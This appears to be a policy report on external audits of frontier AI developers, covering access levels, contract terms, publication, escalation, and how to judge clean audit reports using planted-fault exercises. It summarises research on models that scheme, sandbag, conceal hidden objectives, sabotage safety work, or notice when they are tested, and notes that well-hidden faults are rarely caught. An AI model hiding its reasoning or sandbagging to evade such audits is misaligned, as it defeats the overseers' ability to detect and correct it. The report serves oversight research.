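|---|---|---|
| Queries to the public version | Faults that ordinary users could trigger | Abilities that the safeguards hide |
| A version without safeguards | Roughly how dangerous the model would be if its safeguards failed | Behaviour that none of the auditor's prompts triggers |
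| Fine-tuning and token probabilities | Abilities that further training brings out; how likely rare answers are | Why the model behaves as it does |
| Activations and gradients | Signs of sandbagging or hidden behaviour | Where the behaviour came from |
| Training records and earlier checkpoints | When a behaviour appeared and what rewarded it | How the company uses and supervises the model |
| Staff and internal systems | Whether safeguards and procedures work in practice | Anything outside the agreed scope, or that staff conceal |

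Querying a model can prove that it has a fault, but finding none is much weaker evidence that none exists. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), which Apollo Research helped to write, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that rigorous audits need deeper access.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) draws heavily on that argument. An auditor can try only a tiny share of possible prompts, so the result depends on the auditor's skill at choosing them. Suppose one five-word phrase, drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, triggers a hidden behaviour. There are 10²⁰ such phrases, and trying them all at a million queries a second would take about three million years. An auditor who can look inside the model may find traces of the behaviour without guessing the phrase.

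Apollo Research (2026) gives evaluation awareness as another reason to examine a model's internals, because a deceptive model that recognised a test might not reveal its deception in its answers.

Most of the evidence that white-box methods work comes from models whose weights anyone can download. According to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, no outside evaluator had piloted full white-box access to a closed model as of January 2026, so a commissioner who pays for it is partly funding research.

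Access to token probabilities is a more limited request and can save a great deal of testing. Suppose a model gives a certain one-word answer once in 1,000 attempts. An auditor who can only read answers needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it, whereas one who can see the probability of each token can read the answer's probability from a single attempt. The method helps less with long answers, because a model can word the same dangerous instructions in many ways.

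Access to staff and live systems matters most when the claim is about the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI policy institute GovAI, notes that employees know about practices that nobody has written down. It also cites a flaw in Anthropic's monitoring that METR called "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure. But employees may censor themselves in interviews, or move awkward conversations to channels the auditor can't see.

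### The January 2026 access levels

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues propose three access levels, AL1 to AL3, which describe what an evaluator receives. Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels are a separate scale for how far a reader can rely on an audit.

At AL1, the evaluator can query the model before release, as well as earlier checkpoints and versions without safety training. It can also read the model's chain of thought (its written reasoning) and switch off the model's safety filters. The developer outlines what the training data covered and how the safeguards work. AL2 adds fine-tuning, token probabilities, the filters' responses and a detailed account of how the developer ran its own tests. AL3 adds activations, gradients, direct access to the filters, a breakdown of the training data and the developer's full test reports.

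The paper suggests AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, and AL2 for large jumps in ability. AL3 may suit a model with a large jump in ability if the decision to release it depends on the results. According to the paper, developers could offer AL2 today.

The access levels are matched to the EU Code of Practice, which requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without defining it. They are based partly on what companies already provide. For example, AL2 asks for no more information about training data than AL1 because no company appeared to have disclosed more. The levels are therefore a good guide to what a commissioner can request without surprising a company, but checking a particular claim may require more access.

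AL1 and AL2 both allow at least 20 working days, which is appropriate for most model evaluations under the EU code. Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or rerun failed ones, so they tend to find only the obvious faults. Deeper access does little to help them without time to use it. Developers can reply that a longer evaluation may delay the release, and that the model may change so much in 20 days that the results no longer apply to it.

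A regulator may be able to demand access that a private commissioner has to negotiate. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), draft EU rules specify that the European Commission's powers extend to model weights, hosting infrastructure and every level of access a company gives its own employees.

### What access costs the developer, and how to limit the cost

Developers have good reasons to be careful about the access they give auditors. A dishonest auditor could use a model without safeguards to plan a cyberattack, and someone who stole an auditor's notes could learn how to defeat the filters. Even token probabilities can reveal part of a model's design. A model computes the probabilities of tens of thousands of possible tokens from a much shorter list of internal numbers, and someone who collects enough probabilities can work out how long that list is. Auditors who work for several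 developers may also unintentionally pass know-how from one to another.

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) separates secrets that are valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from secrets that fit into a few sentences, such as the details of an algorithm. A developer can protect bulk data by keeping it on its own machines and restricting how much can leave them. These controls don't protect a secret that an auditor can remember, so the developer has to rely on confidentiality agreements and on cooling-off periods before the auditor may join a competitor. Charnock, Williams and colleagues observe that an auditor bound by a strict cooling-off period could pose less risk than the developer's own employees, who may be able to move straight to a rival.

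For remote work, the developer can keep the model on its own servers, give the auditor temporary accounts and log what the auditor does. But the login details travel over the internet, and attackers often use stolen login details to break into organisations. In an embedded assessment, the auditor can instead use company laptops in a supervised room, though people on the premises may overhear things unrelated to the audit.

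Auditors also have secrets to protect, including their unpublished tests, as Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. An auditor who works on the developer's laptop will find it hard to keep anything from the developer. The auditor can keep the final set of questions elsewhere until the last day of testing. Another option is a secure enclave, such as the protected areas of a chip that Anthropic and the AI Security Institute have tried. However, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues think this technology still needs to become more efficient for large computations.

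The contract should also specify who holds the auditor's notes and activity logs. If the developer can read them all, it will know which employees spoke to the auditor and what they said.

### Examining training and internal use

Even an auditor with full access to the finished model may arrive too late to see how a fault developed. Apollo Research worries mainly about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend. It argues that a scheming model can escape detection only if it times its behaviour well enough never to misbehave visibly and its reasoning is too obscure for anyone to tell what it would do in other circumstances.

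A model partway through training may not yet meet both conditions. For example, it might write out a plan to please its grader, and later keep the plan but stop writing it down. An auditor who tested only the final checkpoint would miss the plan, even though an earlier checkpoint had written it out.

There is some evidence for the first half of Apollo's argument. Charnock, Williams and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 went from remarking that it was being tested 2 per cent of the time to over 20 per cent during one stage of training, so behaviour can clearly change a great deal within a training run. But the argument also requires a tendency to become hidden while persisting, and the o3 figures do not show that. Apollo says it is very uncertain, and that no scheming model has yet emerged outside experiments.

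The simplest training-run assessment tests a series of checkpoints. The auditor can send the developer a fixed set of tests to run, which exposes few secrets but prevents the auditor from following up on a surprising answer. An auditor that can query the checkpoints directly can investigate further. With either method, if a bad tendency rises and then falls, it is hard to tell whether the developer removed it or only hid it.

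To find out what caused a problem in a model's behaviour, the auditor has to look at the examples the model imitated in training, the tasks that earned it rewards and the transcripts of its attempts. These records can show whether the problem came from one bad data set, which is easy to remove, or from hundreds of tasks that each slightly rewarded the same habit.

Apollo also wants developers to share a log of their decisions during training. If a model starts to write about cheating, its developer can fix the task that rewarded cheating, or can train the model on more innocent-looking reasoning until it stops mentioning cheating. The next checkpoint may look equally clean either way, but only fixing the task removes the cause. Nobody yet knows how much of this retraining is too much, so for now an auditor can report it but can't measure it against a standard.

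All this can run alongside training, so it needn't delay a release. The larger drawback for the developer is exposing its training methods, which are among its most valuable secrets. Apollo suggests starting with an old training run, or with only the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave differently. The auditor could also write instructions for an AI model to scan the data on the developer's machines, and receive only the scores. In any case, the developer has to keep checkpoints and records that it might otherwise delete, so the parties should sign the contract before training begins.

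Apollo doubts that training-run assessments would do much to help developers find expensive bugs, because developers already look hard for faults that make a model less useful and know their own systems better than outsiders do. Outsiders are most useful for finding faults that developers have little commercial reason to look for, so a commissioner who wants a training-run assessment will probably have to insist on one.

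Charnock, Williams and colleagues point out that a model built only for internal use may escape the tests that developers arrange before a public release. It may also have fewer guardrails than a public model. An auditor who wants to know whether the company's monitoring would stop such a model has to test the live system, where a test attack can set off false alarms or disrupt real work. The developer can tag the auditor's traffic so that staff can filter out the alerts, but the test then won't show how staff respond to a real alert.

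### When a report expires

The specification should name the changes that would make the report obsolete. The AI Security Institute lists several that call for new tests, including new tools such as web search, fine-tuning for a particular field, and a longer context window (the amount of text the model can handle at once). Charnock, Williams and colleagues add to this list more computing power at the time of use, wider permissions for agents, serious incidents, the failure of a safeguard, and changes to monitoring. A report can also go out of date without any change by the developer if someone else releases software that gets more out of the same model.

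Few of these changes should invalidate a whole report. A new search tool may undermine a conclusion about what an agent can do without affecting one about how the company stores its model weights. It makes sense to list the relevant changes next to each claim and say whether each change invalidates the claim or only requires a retest.

Only the developer can see many of these changes, so the contract must oblige it to disclose them. The contract must also set a fixed expiry date for the audit report, in case the developer fails to disclose a change. Suppose each week brings a 5 per cent chance of a change that would invalidate the report. The report would have about an even chance of still being valid after 13 weeks and a 7 per cent chance after a year. A commissioner that ordered a new report only once a year would rely on an invalid one about two-thirds of the time, on average.

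### A checklist for the contract

Charnock, Williams and colleagues organise the terms of an embedded assessment around seven questions, most of which also apply to other audits. On the first question, they focus on risks from internal use.

| Question | Main options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What will the auditor examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; limits on what agents can reach and do; alignment, or whether models behave as intended | All of these, as a minimum |
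| How will it gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All of these, with the same access as employees who do similar work; reasons for any refusal |
| How long will it stay? | A fixed period, a flexible one, or continuously | Continuously |
| When will it come? | When the developer chooses, on a schedule, after certain events, or unannounced | Continuous presence, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
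| What terms will apply? | Access, security, independence, legal protection | Agree all of them in advance |
| What will the public learn? | Nothing, that the assessment took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who will hear of serious concerns? | No set procedure, a senior safety employee, the board, or a government body | The senior employee, then the board; government later, as a last resort |

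Where auditors can't be present continuously, the paper recommends periodic visits of flexible length and a follow-up whenever something important changes. Visits are easier to organise if the developer chooses the timing, but it may then invite auditors when it expects a good result.

The American nuclear regulator stations at least two inspectors at every nuclear power plant. If each of the six developers in the White House agreement hosted two auditors, that would require 12 auditors in total, about a third of METR's staff. That is feasible for a while, but each pair would have to cover a whole company, and they would need colleagues outside it to check that they hadn't grown too close to their hosts.

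The AI Evaluator Forum has also published template terms for outside evaluations. Its 2025 standard, AEF-1, sets minimum operating conditions, including enough technical access to assess whatever the evaluator is examining. According to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, it recommends sharing the model's standing instructions, information about its training, the developer's own test results and any known weaknesses. It also recommends letting evaluators fine-tune a model if customers can. An auditor can cite AEF-1 in a negotiation, but how much access is "enough" depends on the claim being audited, so the parties can still disagree about whether the auditor needs access to the model's internals.

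In September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, set out five conditions for embedded work:

1. Evaluators are independent and control what they write. AI companies don't own them or give them other significant business, and no payment depends on the findings.
2. Each company hosts several evaluation organisations with different expertise, which are free to say where they disagree.
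3. Evaluators can disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board.
4. Companies can't punish evaluators for unflattering findings, whether through lawsuits or by cutting off their funding.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the company's highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other outsiders.

The signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, but also the heads of Transluce and FAR.AI, which could win embedded work. The second condition would create more of that work, but it would also address a real problem, because a single small auditor has nobody to contradict it.

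### Publishing the findings

An auditor has editorial control if the developer can comment on a draft but can't change its conclusions. GovAI's paper and the open letter both require this, but both also allow the developer to request redactions. The value of the auditor's control therefore depends on what the developer may remove.

The letter limits redactions to critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, individual privacy, security and public safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a list that includes "commercially sensitive" information, according to Charnock, Williams and colleagues. He adds that a developer may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. But a finding that a company's monitoring misses half of all attacks is both unfavourable and commercially sensitive, and a developer could easily persuade itself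 that it was removing the finding because of its commercial sensitivity. The letter's narrower wording makes that harder.

A good redaction clause would set a deadline for redaction requests and require the developer to give a reason for each one. The auditor would mark every gap and say whether it affects the conclusions. This is not yet normal practice, since METR's 2026 report on four developers omits some context without marking each omission. If the parties disagree about a redaction, a neutral expert they chose in advance could read the full text and decide.

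Developers also worry that a voluntary audit could create evidence against them in court, while competitors that refuse audits create none. After a data breach at the American bank Capital One, for example, a judge ordered the bank to hand over a security consultant's report on the breach. The complaint is fair, and the best answer is to require audits of all developers. Until then, insurers and customers can at least treat a refusal as a bad sign. The contract can also require the auditor to warn the developer, where the law permits, of any legal demand for its records, and to ask the court to keep them confidential.

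A more drastic concession is an exit clause, which lets the developer block publication of the findings. Under the version that Charnock, Williams and colleagues describe, a public notice would still give the audit's purpose and dates. Suppose ten developers commission audits and four block damaging findings. Readers would see six good reports and four notices without findings, and would probably suspect those four companies. Without the notices, they would see only the six good reports. The notice is therefore essential if a commissioner accepts an exit clause. GovAI's paper recommends a guarantee that the developer can't block publication.

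The developer also needs time to fix faults before the auditor describes them in public, since publishing a working attack on an unrepaired system mainly helps attackers. But an open-ended delay would let the developer bury the finding by never finishing the repair. The contract should limit the delay, after which the auditor publishes the fault and its severity but not the instructions for exploiting it. How much detail to publish about test methods is less clear. The AI Security Institute treats it as an open question, because details that let others check a result may also help them reproduce a dangerous ability.

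If the audit is meant to inform a release decision, repairs must also be finished before launch. With 20 working days for testing, ten for repairs and five for retesting (the last two figures are illustrative), the auditor must start at least seven weeks before launch. Developers who hand over a model only a week before launch have in practice decided to release it whatever the auditor finds.

A confidentiality agreement is reasonable as long as it lists its exceptions. The auditor should always be free to disclose that the audit took place and on what terms, to speak to the board, and to report to the authorities where whistleblower law protects doing so. The auditor also needs a safe harbour, which is the developer's promise not to sue over good-faith work within the agreed scope. Without it, the auditor may avoid the most revealing tests for fear of a lawsuit.

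A fixed term also protects a critical auditor's access and funding, but only until the contract ends.

### Urgent findings and disagreements

Some findings can't wait for a quarterly report. Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend that a named senior employee, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, receive the findings and answer for the company's response. If a finding is very serious or the response is poor, the matter should go to the board or a similar body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, because the senior employee may have reasons to play down bad news or may lack the power to stop a profitable project.

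They do not specify how serious a finding must be before it goes to the board, and they set no deadlines. A contract needs both a severity threshold and deadlines. The terms below are examples.

| Finding | Who hears first, and how fast | If the response is inadequate |
|---|---|---|
| Harm under way, such as an agent attacking another company | Security staff on duty and the senior safety employee, within an hour | The board, the same day |
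| A serious fault that could cause harm before the next report | The senior safety employee, within 24 hours | The board, after five working days |
| Evidence that a model is unsafe to release | The senior safety employee and the board, before the decision | A public statement of the auditor's dissent |
| Other faults | The team responsible, in the next regular report | A public list of unresolved faults |

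An hour is a reasonable limit because the auditor only has to make a telephone call, and can do so before it is sure of the facts. The time allowed for repairs should depend on the fault. Anthropic needed less than 24 hours to fix a bug that had left some of its agents' activity unmonitored, but a fault in the model itself may require new training.

None of the escalation routes in GovAI's paper involves warning the victim. If an auditor had noticed the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening, Hugging Face would have needed the warning at least as urgently as OpenAI's board. The contract should require the developer to warn affected outsiders immediately, and allow the auditor to warn them if the developer doesn't.

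Developers are wary of auditors who can report to the government, and some may refuse to host them. Charnock, Williams and colleagues would reserve such reports for cases that the board has failed to resolve, and they accept that this route may be hard to set up while audits are voluntary. The contract has to name the government body and specify what the auditor may tell it. California's Office of Emergency Services is one candidate, since frontier developers must already send it summaries of the risks from internal use of their models.

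When a developer and an auditor disagree, the right response depends on what they disagree about. If the developer says a test was faulty, a second team can rerun it. If they agree on the facts but not on their importance, the auditor can publish the developer's reply next to its own view. If the developer accepts the finding but still wants to release the model, the auditor can't stop the release unless a law or contract gives it that power. An insurer can refuse cover and a customer can refuse to buy, but a developer that commissioned its own audit faces no such consequence unless it agreed to one beforehand.

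If the board ignores an auditor's warnings, the auditor should be able to resign and announce its resignation publicly. Individual members of the audit team also need protection. GovAI's paper recommends that they be able to report serious safety concerns to the authorities without retaliation from the developer or their own employer, which may want to keep the developer as a client.

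## Judging a report that finds nothing wrong

When an auditor gets the access it asked for, keeps control of what it publishes, and reports no serious fault, the commissioner still has to decide how much more confident to be that the system is safe.

### How far a clean report should change a reader's mind

An insurer (all figures in this example are invented) thinks 20 per cent of systems like the one it is considering have a serious fault. Its auditor reports 60 per cent of serious faults, but also wrongly reports a serious fault in 5 per cent of sound systems.

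Out of 1,000 such systems, 200 are faulty and 800 are sound. The auditor gives clean reports to 80 of the faulty systems and 760 of the sound ones, so 80 of the 840 clean reports, or about 9.5 per cent, cover a faulty system. The clean report has therefore roughly halved the insurer's estimate from 20 per cent. A fault report would have raised it to 75 per cent, because 120 of the auditor's 160 fault reports are correct.

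The calculation is shorter in odds, meaning the chance of a fault divided by the chance of no fault. The insurer starts with odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. If *r* is the share of faults the auditor reports and *f* is its false alarm rate, a clean report multiplies the odds by

(1 − *r*) / (1 − *f*).

Here that is 0.4/0.95, or about 0.42. A fault report multiplies them by *r*/*f*, which is 12.

Two readers can correctly draw very different conclusions from the same clean report if they started with different estimates of the chance that the system has a problem. A reader who started at 50 per cent should end at about 30, and one who started at 5 per cent should end at about 2. A commissioner should write down its starting estimate before opening the report, since it will be tempted to adjust the estimate afterwards.

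Suppose the auditor wants to keep its client and suppresses half the findings it would have reported. It then clears 140 faulty systems and 780 sound ones, and the chance of a fault after a clean report rises to about 15 per cent. The insurer would receive more clean reports, but each would be weaker evidence that a system is sound.

The insurer could hire another auditor with the same error rates. If the two are independent, meaning that the new auditor is equally likely to miss a fault whether or not the first one missed it, the new auditor will clear 32 of the 80 remaining faulty systems and 722 of the 760 sound ones. After two clean reports, the chance of a fault therefore falls to about 4 per cent. But if the new auditor uses the same tests and misses the same faults, it will clear all 80, and the chance will stay at 9.5 per cent however many times the insurer repeats the audit.

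Most pairs of auditors probably fall in between. If the new auditor catches only a fifth of the faults its predecessor missed, the insurer's figure is about 8 per cent. The insurer should therefore choose an auditor who works differently, even if that auditor's detection rate is slightly lower.

### Estimating the detection rate with planted faults

The 60 per cent in the example was an assumption. Auditors seldom know their own detection rate, because nobody tells them about the faults they missed. A commissioner can estimate it by planting faults, in roughly these steps:

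1. Choose faults that would refute the claim under audit. For the insurer's coding agent, these could be sessions in which the agent opened files outside its permissions.
2. Have someone other than the auditor plant them, and check that each fault really works.
3. Mix them with sound examples, so that an auditor can't score well by reporting everything.
4. Write down what will count as finding a fault.
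5. Let the auditor work as it would on a real job, without knowing how many faults there are.
6. Give the answers to a judge who doesn't know which auditor wrote them.

The judge needs rules fixed in advance because auditors often come close to identifying a problem. For example, an auditor might notice that an agent behaves oddly around passwords but not work out that it copies them. Counting such partial answers as finds can change the detection rate considerably, and people who have already seen the answers may choose the rule that suits them.

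*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) is a good example of the discipline required. Its researchers planted flaws in models that predict whether patients will die or become dependent, for example by reversing the effect of age, and asked a language model to find the flaws using only queries. They recorded their plan and judging rules on 9 November 2026, before training any of the models, and their amendments before the first run. They froze the language model's replies before judging them.

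A commissioner could add 20 invented violations to the coding agent's session logs in a few days. The share that the reviewers find would give the detection rate needed for the 3/*n* bound. Planting a fault in a model is harder because it means training a special copy, which usually requires the developer's help. Somebody must then make sure the copy never reaches customers.

If the auditor finds 12 of 20 planted faults, the best estimate of its detection rate is 60 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 36 to 81 per cent. An auditor with a true rate of 36 per cent would find 12 or more only one time in 40, and one with a true rate of 81 per cent would find 12 or fewer just as rarely. A clean report would lower the insurer's figure from 20 per cent to about 14 if the true rate is at the bottom of this range, and to about 5 if it is at the top. An insurer that refuses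 cover above 10 per cent couldn't tell from this test whether the audit was good enough.

Testing the auditor on more faults narrows the range for its detection rate. If it found 60 of 100, the range would be about 50 to 70 per cent. Splitting the faults into types widens the range again. An auditor that finds all five faults of one type may still have a true detection rate as low as 48 per cent for that type.

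The false alarm rate matters less to a reader of clean reports. If the auditor wrongly flags one of 20 sound systems, its true false alarm rate could be as high as 25 per cent. Even then, the insurer would put the chance that a system with a clean report is unsound at about 12 per cent instead of 9.5.

### What blind auditing exercises have found

Researchers have run several exercises of this kind, often called auditing games, in which one team hides a fault and another looks for it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, a form of reward hacking, and then to conceal it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. An audit can therefore expose a concealed goal, but three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere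 from 19 to 99 per cent.

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Researchers at Anthropic therefore gave the same challenge to an AI agent. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, the agent won 42 per cent of the time when the researchers pooled findings from many runs, but far less often in single runs.

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test with 14 hidden behaviours, including constant flattery and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They used two methods to teach each behaviour and two to train the models not to confess it, which gave 56 models. An AI investigator examined every model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each attempt. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

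The investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58 per cent with the best tool, which had another model write many varied texts for the target to continue. Tools that read or alter a model's internals helped on the easiest models but made the investigator slightly worse on those trained more strongly against confessing. A commissioner therefore can't assume that an auditor with white-box access learned much from it.

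The success rate also depended heavily on the fault. Using conversation alone, the investigator recognised an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but recognised a habit of deferring to users who were wrong in only 17. Across all tools, it averaged 51 per cent on models with the easiest combination of training methods and 22 per cent on those with the hardest. An auditor who quotes a single detection rate should therefore have to say which faults it applies to. These figures also somewhat overstate what a real auditor would achieve, since a real auditor wouldn't get credit for making ten accusations of which one was correct. Because every model had a planted fault, the test didn't measure false alarms.

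Anthropic included benign models when it tested its own pre-release audit. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on five versions of a Claude model, three trained to sabotage the company's work and two benign. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test transcripts. A researcher who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to judge the models, and classified all five correctly.

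The agent alone would have exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but lost it when averaging and summarising thousands of transcripts. The researcher found it by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. A commissioner should therefore ask whether anyone did this before the auditor declared a model clean. However, the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing, and Treutlein and colleagues expect models whose sabotage looked like honest mistakes to be much harder to catch.

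Results were worse when the people who planted the faults tried to hide them. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise at the UK's AI Security Institute in which a team examined five models, two of which underperformed on purpose. After 160 hours, the team had classified one model correctly. It had flagged all three sound models, and the only model it cleared was underperforming on purpose. After a further 80 hours, in which it could also train the models, it classified two of the five correctly.

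The exercise produced one useful method: training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer restored its full performance every time. The training sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so it can't reliably identify sandbagging. An auditor can still use it to measure what a model can do without settling whether the model was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues warn that results from one team and ten models (including those in a trial game) can't provide a detection rate for general use.

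The newest exercise, reported in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), tested far more auditors. With help from AI tools, 25 people examined the records of 22 research projects, 12 of which a researcher had deliberately corrupted. They completed 104 audits in total, each lasting up to 90 minutes.

The auditors estimated the probability of sabotage in each project. When an estimate of at least 54 per cent counted as an alarm, they flagged 51 per cent of the corrupted projects and 31 per cent of the sound ones, so a clean report would lower the insurer's own estimate from 20 to about 15 per cent. With the cut-off at 30 per cent, they flagged 82 per cent of the corrupted projects but also 73 per cent of the sound ones, and a clean report would lower the insurer's estimate to about 14 per cent. The lower cut-off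 would therefore give the insurer many more alarms to investigate but make a clean report hardly more informative.

Identifying what was wrong was harder still. The human auditors fully identified a planted fault in only 17 per cent of their opportunities. The best AI auditor, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, averaged 32 per cent even though it couldn't run experiments, but Shenoy and colleagues can't rule out that its lead over the humans was due to chance.

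None of these exercises audited a whole company, but they suggest that the insurer's assumption of 60 per cent is reasonable for faults that nobody has tried to hide and optimistic for well-hidden ones.

### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

A detection rate measured on planted faults may not apply to natural ones. A planted fault usually comes from brief training on one behaviour, whereas a natural one may develop gradually from many parts of a model's training.

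*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) shows how damage from training can distort a test. A "model organism" is a model in which researchers have planted a behaviour. The paper compares two models that showed the same harmless quirk about 71 per cent of the time. One answered ordinary questions normally, while the other had been damaged by its training and repeated itself. A tool for reading models' internals picked up traces of the quirk more often in the healthy model. An auditor who practised on the damaged one might have concluded that the tool was useless.

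Planting a fault can also make it too easy to find. Narrow training sometimes leaves obvious traces inside a model, and a tool that detects those traces may find nothing in a model whose fault arose naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models may be easier to audit for this reason. Taylor and colleagues worry instead that a model trained directly to sandbag may be harder to catch than one that started sandbagging by accident, because it doesn't need to reason about sandbagging in writing.

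The choice of planted faults matters as well. One person corrupted all 12 projects in the November exercise. Shenoy and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, caution that their collection of faults doesn't represent research sabotage in general. No human or AI auditor identified any fault in the two attacks the saboteur expected to be hardest to catch. An average over all the planted faults would therefore overstate an auditor's chances of catching an opponent who waits for a good opportunity.

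One reply is to make better planted faults. Wang and colleagues propose checking that the altered model shows the behaviour reliably, keeps its general abilities, and otherwise writes and processes text much as the original did. They retrained copies of 80 damaged models from an earlier collection, using preferences between answers instead of examples to imitate, and this restored much of what the models had lost. They also suggest blending the altered model's weights with the original's. Another reply, from Sheshadri and colleagues, is to plant each behaviour in several ways. If an auditor finds a fault regardless of how it was planted, there is more reason to expect that the auditor would find a natural one.

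Commissioners could also test an auditor with real faults. Developers sometimes discover a problem after training and keep the old checkpoint, which they could give to an auditor without mentioning the problem. There won't be many of these checkpoints, and the test would cover only faults that somebody has already found, which are probably easier to find than most.

None of these replies fully answers the objection, but without a test, even an imperfect one, the commissioner can only guess whether to trust a clean report. Bad results are the most useful, because if an auditor misses crude planted faults, the commissioner has good reason to distrust its clean reports. Finding them all shows only that the auditor meets a minimum standard.

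### Re-inspecting a sample of audits

Planted faults test what an auditor can do, but a capable auditor may still do a careless job. Somebody has to recheck finished audits to catch careless work, as engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) does this for the auditors of American public companies, and is the model for the "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose. It inspects firms with at least 100 such clients every year and smaller firms at least every three years. Its main measure is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The company's accounts may still be correct when this happens, as the PCAOB (2026) notes in its report on Deloitte. Checking the evidence is a sensible way to judge clean reports, because inspectors can do it without knowing whether the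 conclusion was true.

*Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the latest rates for the six largest firms.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four together | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

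Across all the firms it inspected, the PCAOB found that auditors had failed to support their opinions in 46 per cent of the audits it reviewed in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024. Auditors of brokerage firms did worse, with faults in 66 per cent of the audits inspected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). The PCAOB selects most of the public-company audits it inspects because they look risky, so the 2023 and 2024 rates probably overstate the share of all such audits that fall short. Even so, financial auditors have had decades of written standards and still often fail to support their opinions. AI auditors, who have no such standards, are unlikely to do better.

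The sudden improvement in the Big Four's inspection results in 2025 is hard to interpret. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, but CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) argues that inspectors may have become more lenient. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. If the earlier trend had continued, the deficiency rate would have been 14 to 17 per cent, but it was 8. The PCAOB published a staff study to explain the previous year's smaller improvement but did not publish one for 2025.

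The post is admittedly speculative, because the law keeps most of the process confidential. Audit firms see a draft of the inspection report and can challenge its findings in private, so the public can't tell whether the inspectors found fewer problems or somebody removed some from the draft. A low deficiency rate is in effect a clean report on the auditors, and it presents readers with the same difficulty as any other clean report.

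An AI inspectorate could make clean reports easier to judge by publishing how many draft findings it dropped and why. It could also test its inspectors occasionally by giving them an audit file with a known gap, without telling them. The CLS Blue Sky Blog post suggests that companies ask their auditors what changed between the draft inspection report and the published one, and a commissioner can ask an AI auditor the same question.

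The market for AI audits is so small that re-examining a random sample of whole audits would be a slow way to catch careless auditors. If an inspector re-examined a random fifth of all audits, and a careless auditor did two a year, the chance of picking at least one of that auditor's audits would be 36 per cent in the first year and 74 per cent over three years. Re-examining a random part of every audit would be better. Until an official inspectorate exists, Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public assessments of audit quality.

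### Repeat audits and coverage records

A commissioner who can't inspect the auditor's files can order another audit, and the November exercise gives some idea of how much this helps. Shenoy and colleagues gave auditors a full point for identifying a fault and half a point for a partial answer. A single audit scored 21.9 per cent of the possible points on average. Taking the better answer from two audits raised this to 33.9 per cent, and using every audit of each project (between three and six) raised it to 47 per cent.

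If the audits had been independent and every fault equally hard to find, two audits combined would have scored about 39 per cent. The actual score was lower because some faults were hard for everybody. There were 16 faults, out of 33, that no human auditor identified even in part. AI auditors fully identified some of these, while humans found one that every AI auditor missed, so mixed teams are likely to do better than larger teams of only humans or only AIs. The human and AI audits together still left 13 faults not fully identified. To achieve these scores, a reader would also have to pick the correct answer out of several conflicting ones.

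Repeating an audit with the same auditor may add nothing. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, the language model examined each flawed model three times. Six flaws reversed the effect of a patient's characteristic. The language model found the same five on every run and never found the sixth, although a fixed audit script found all six.

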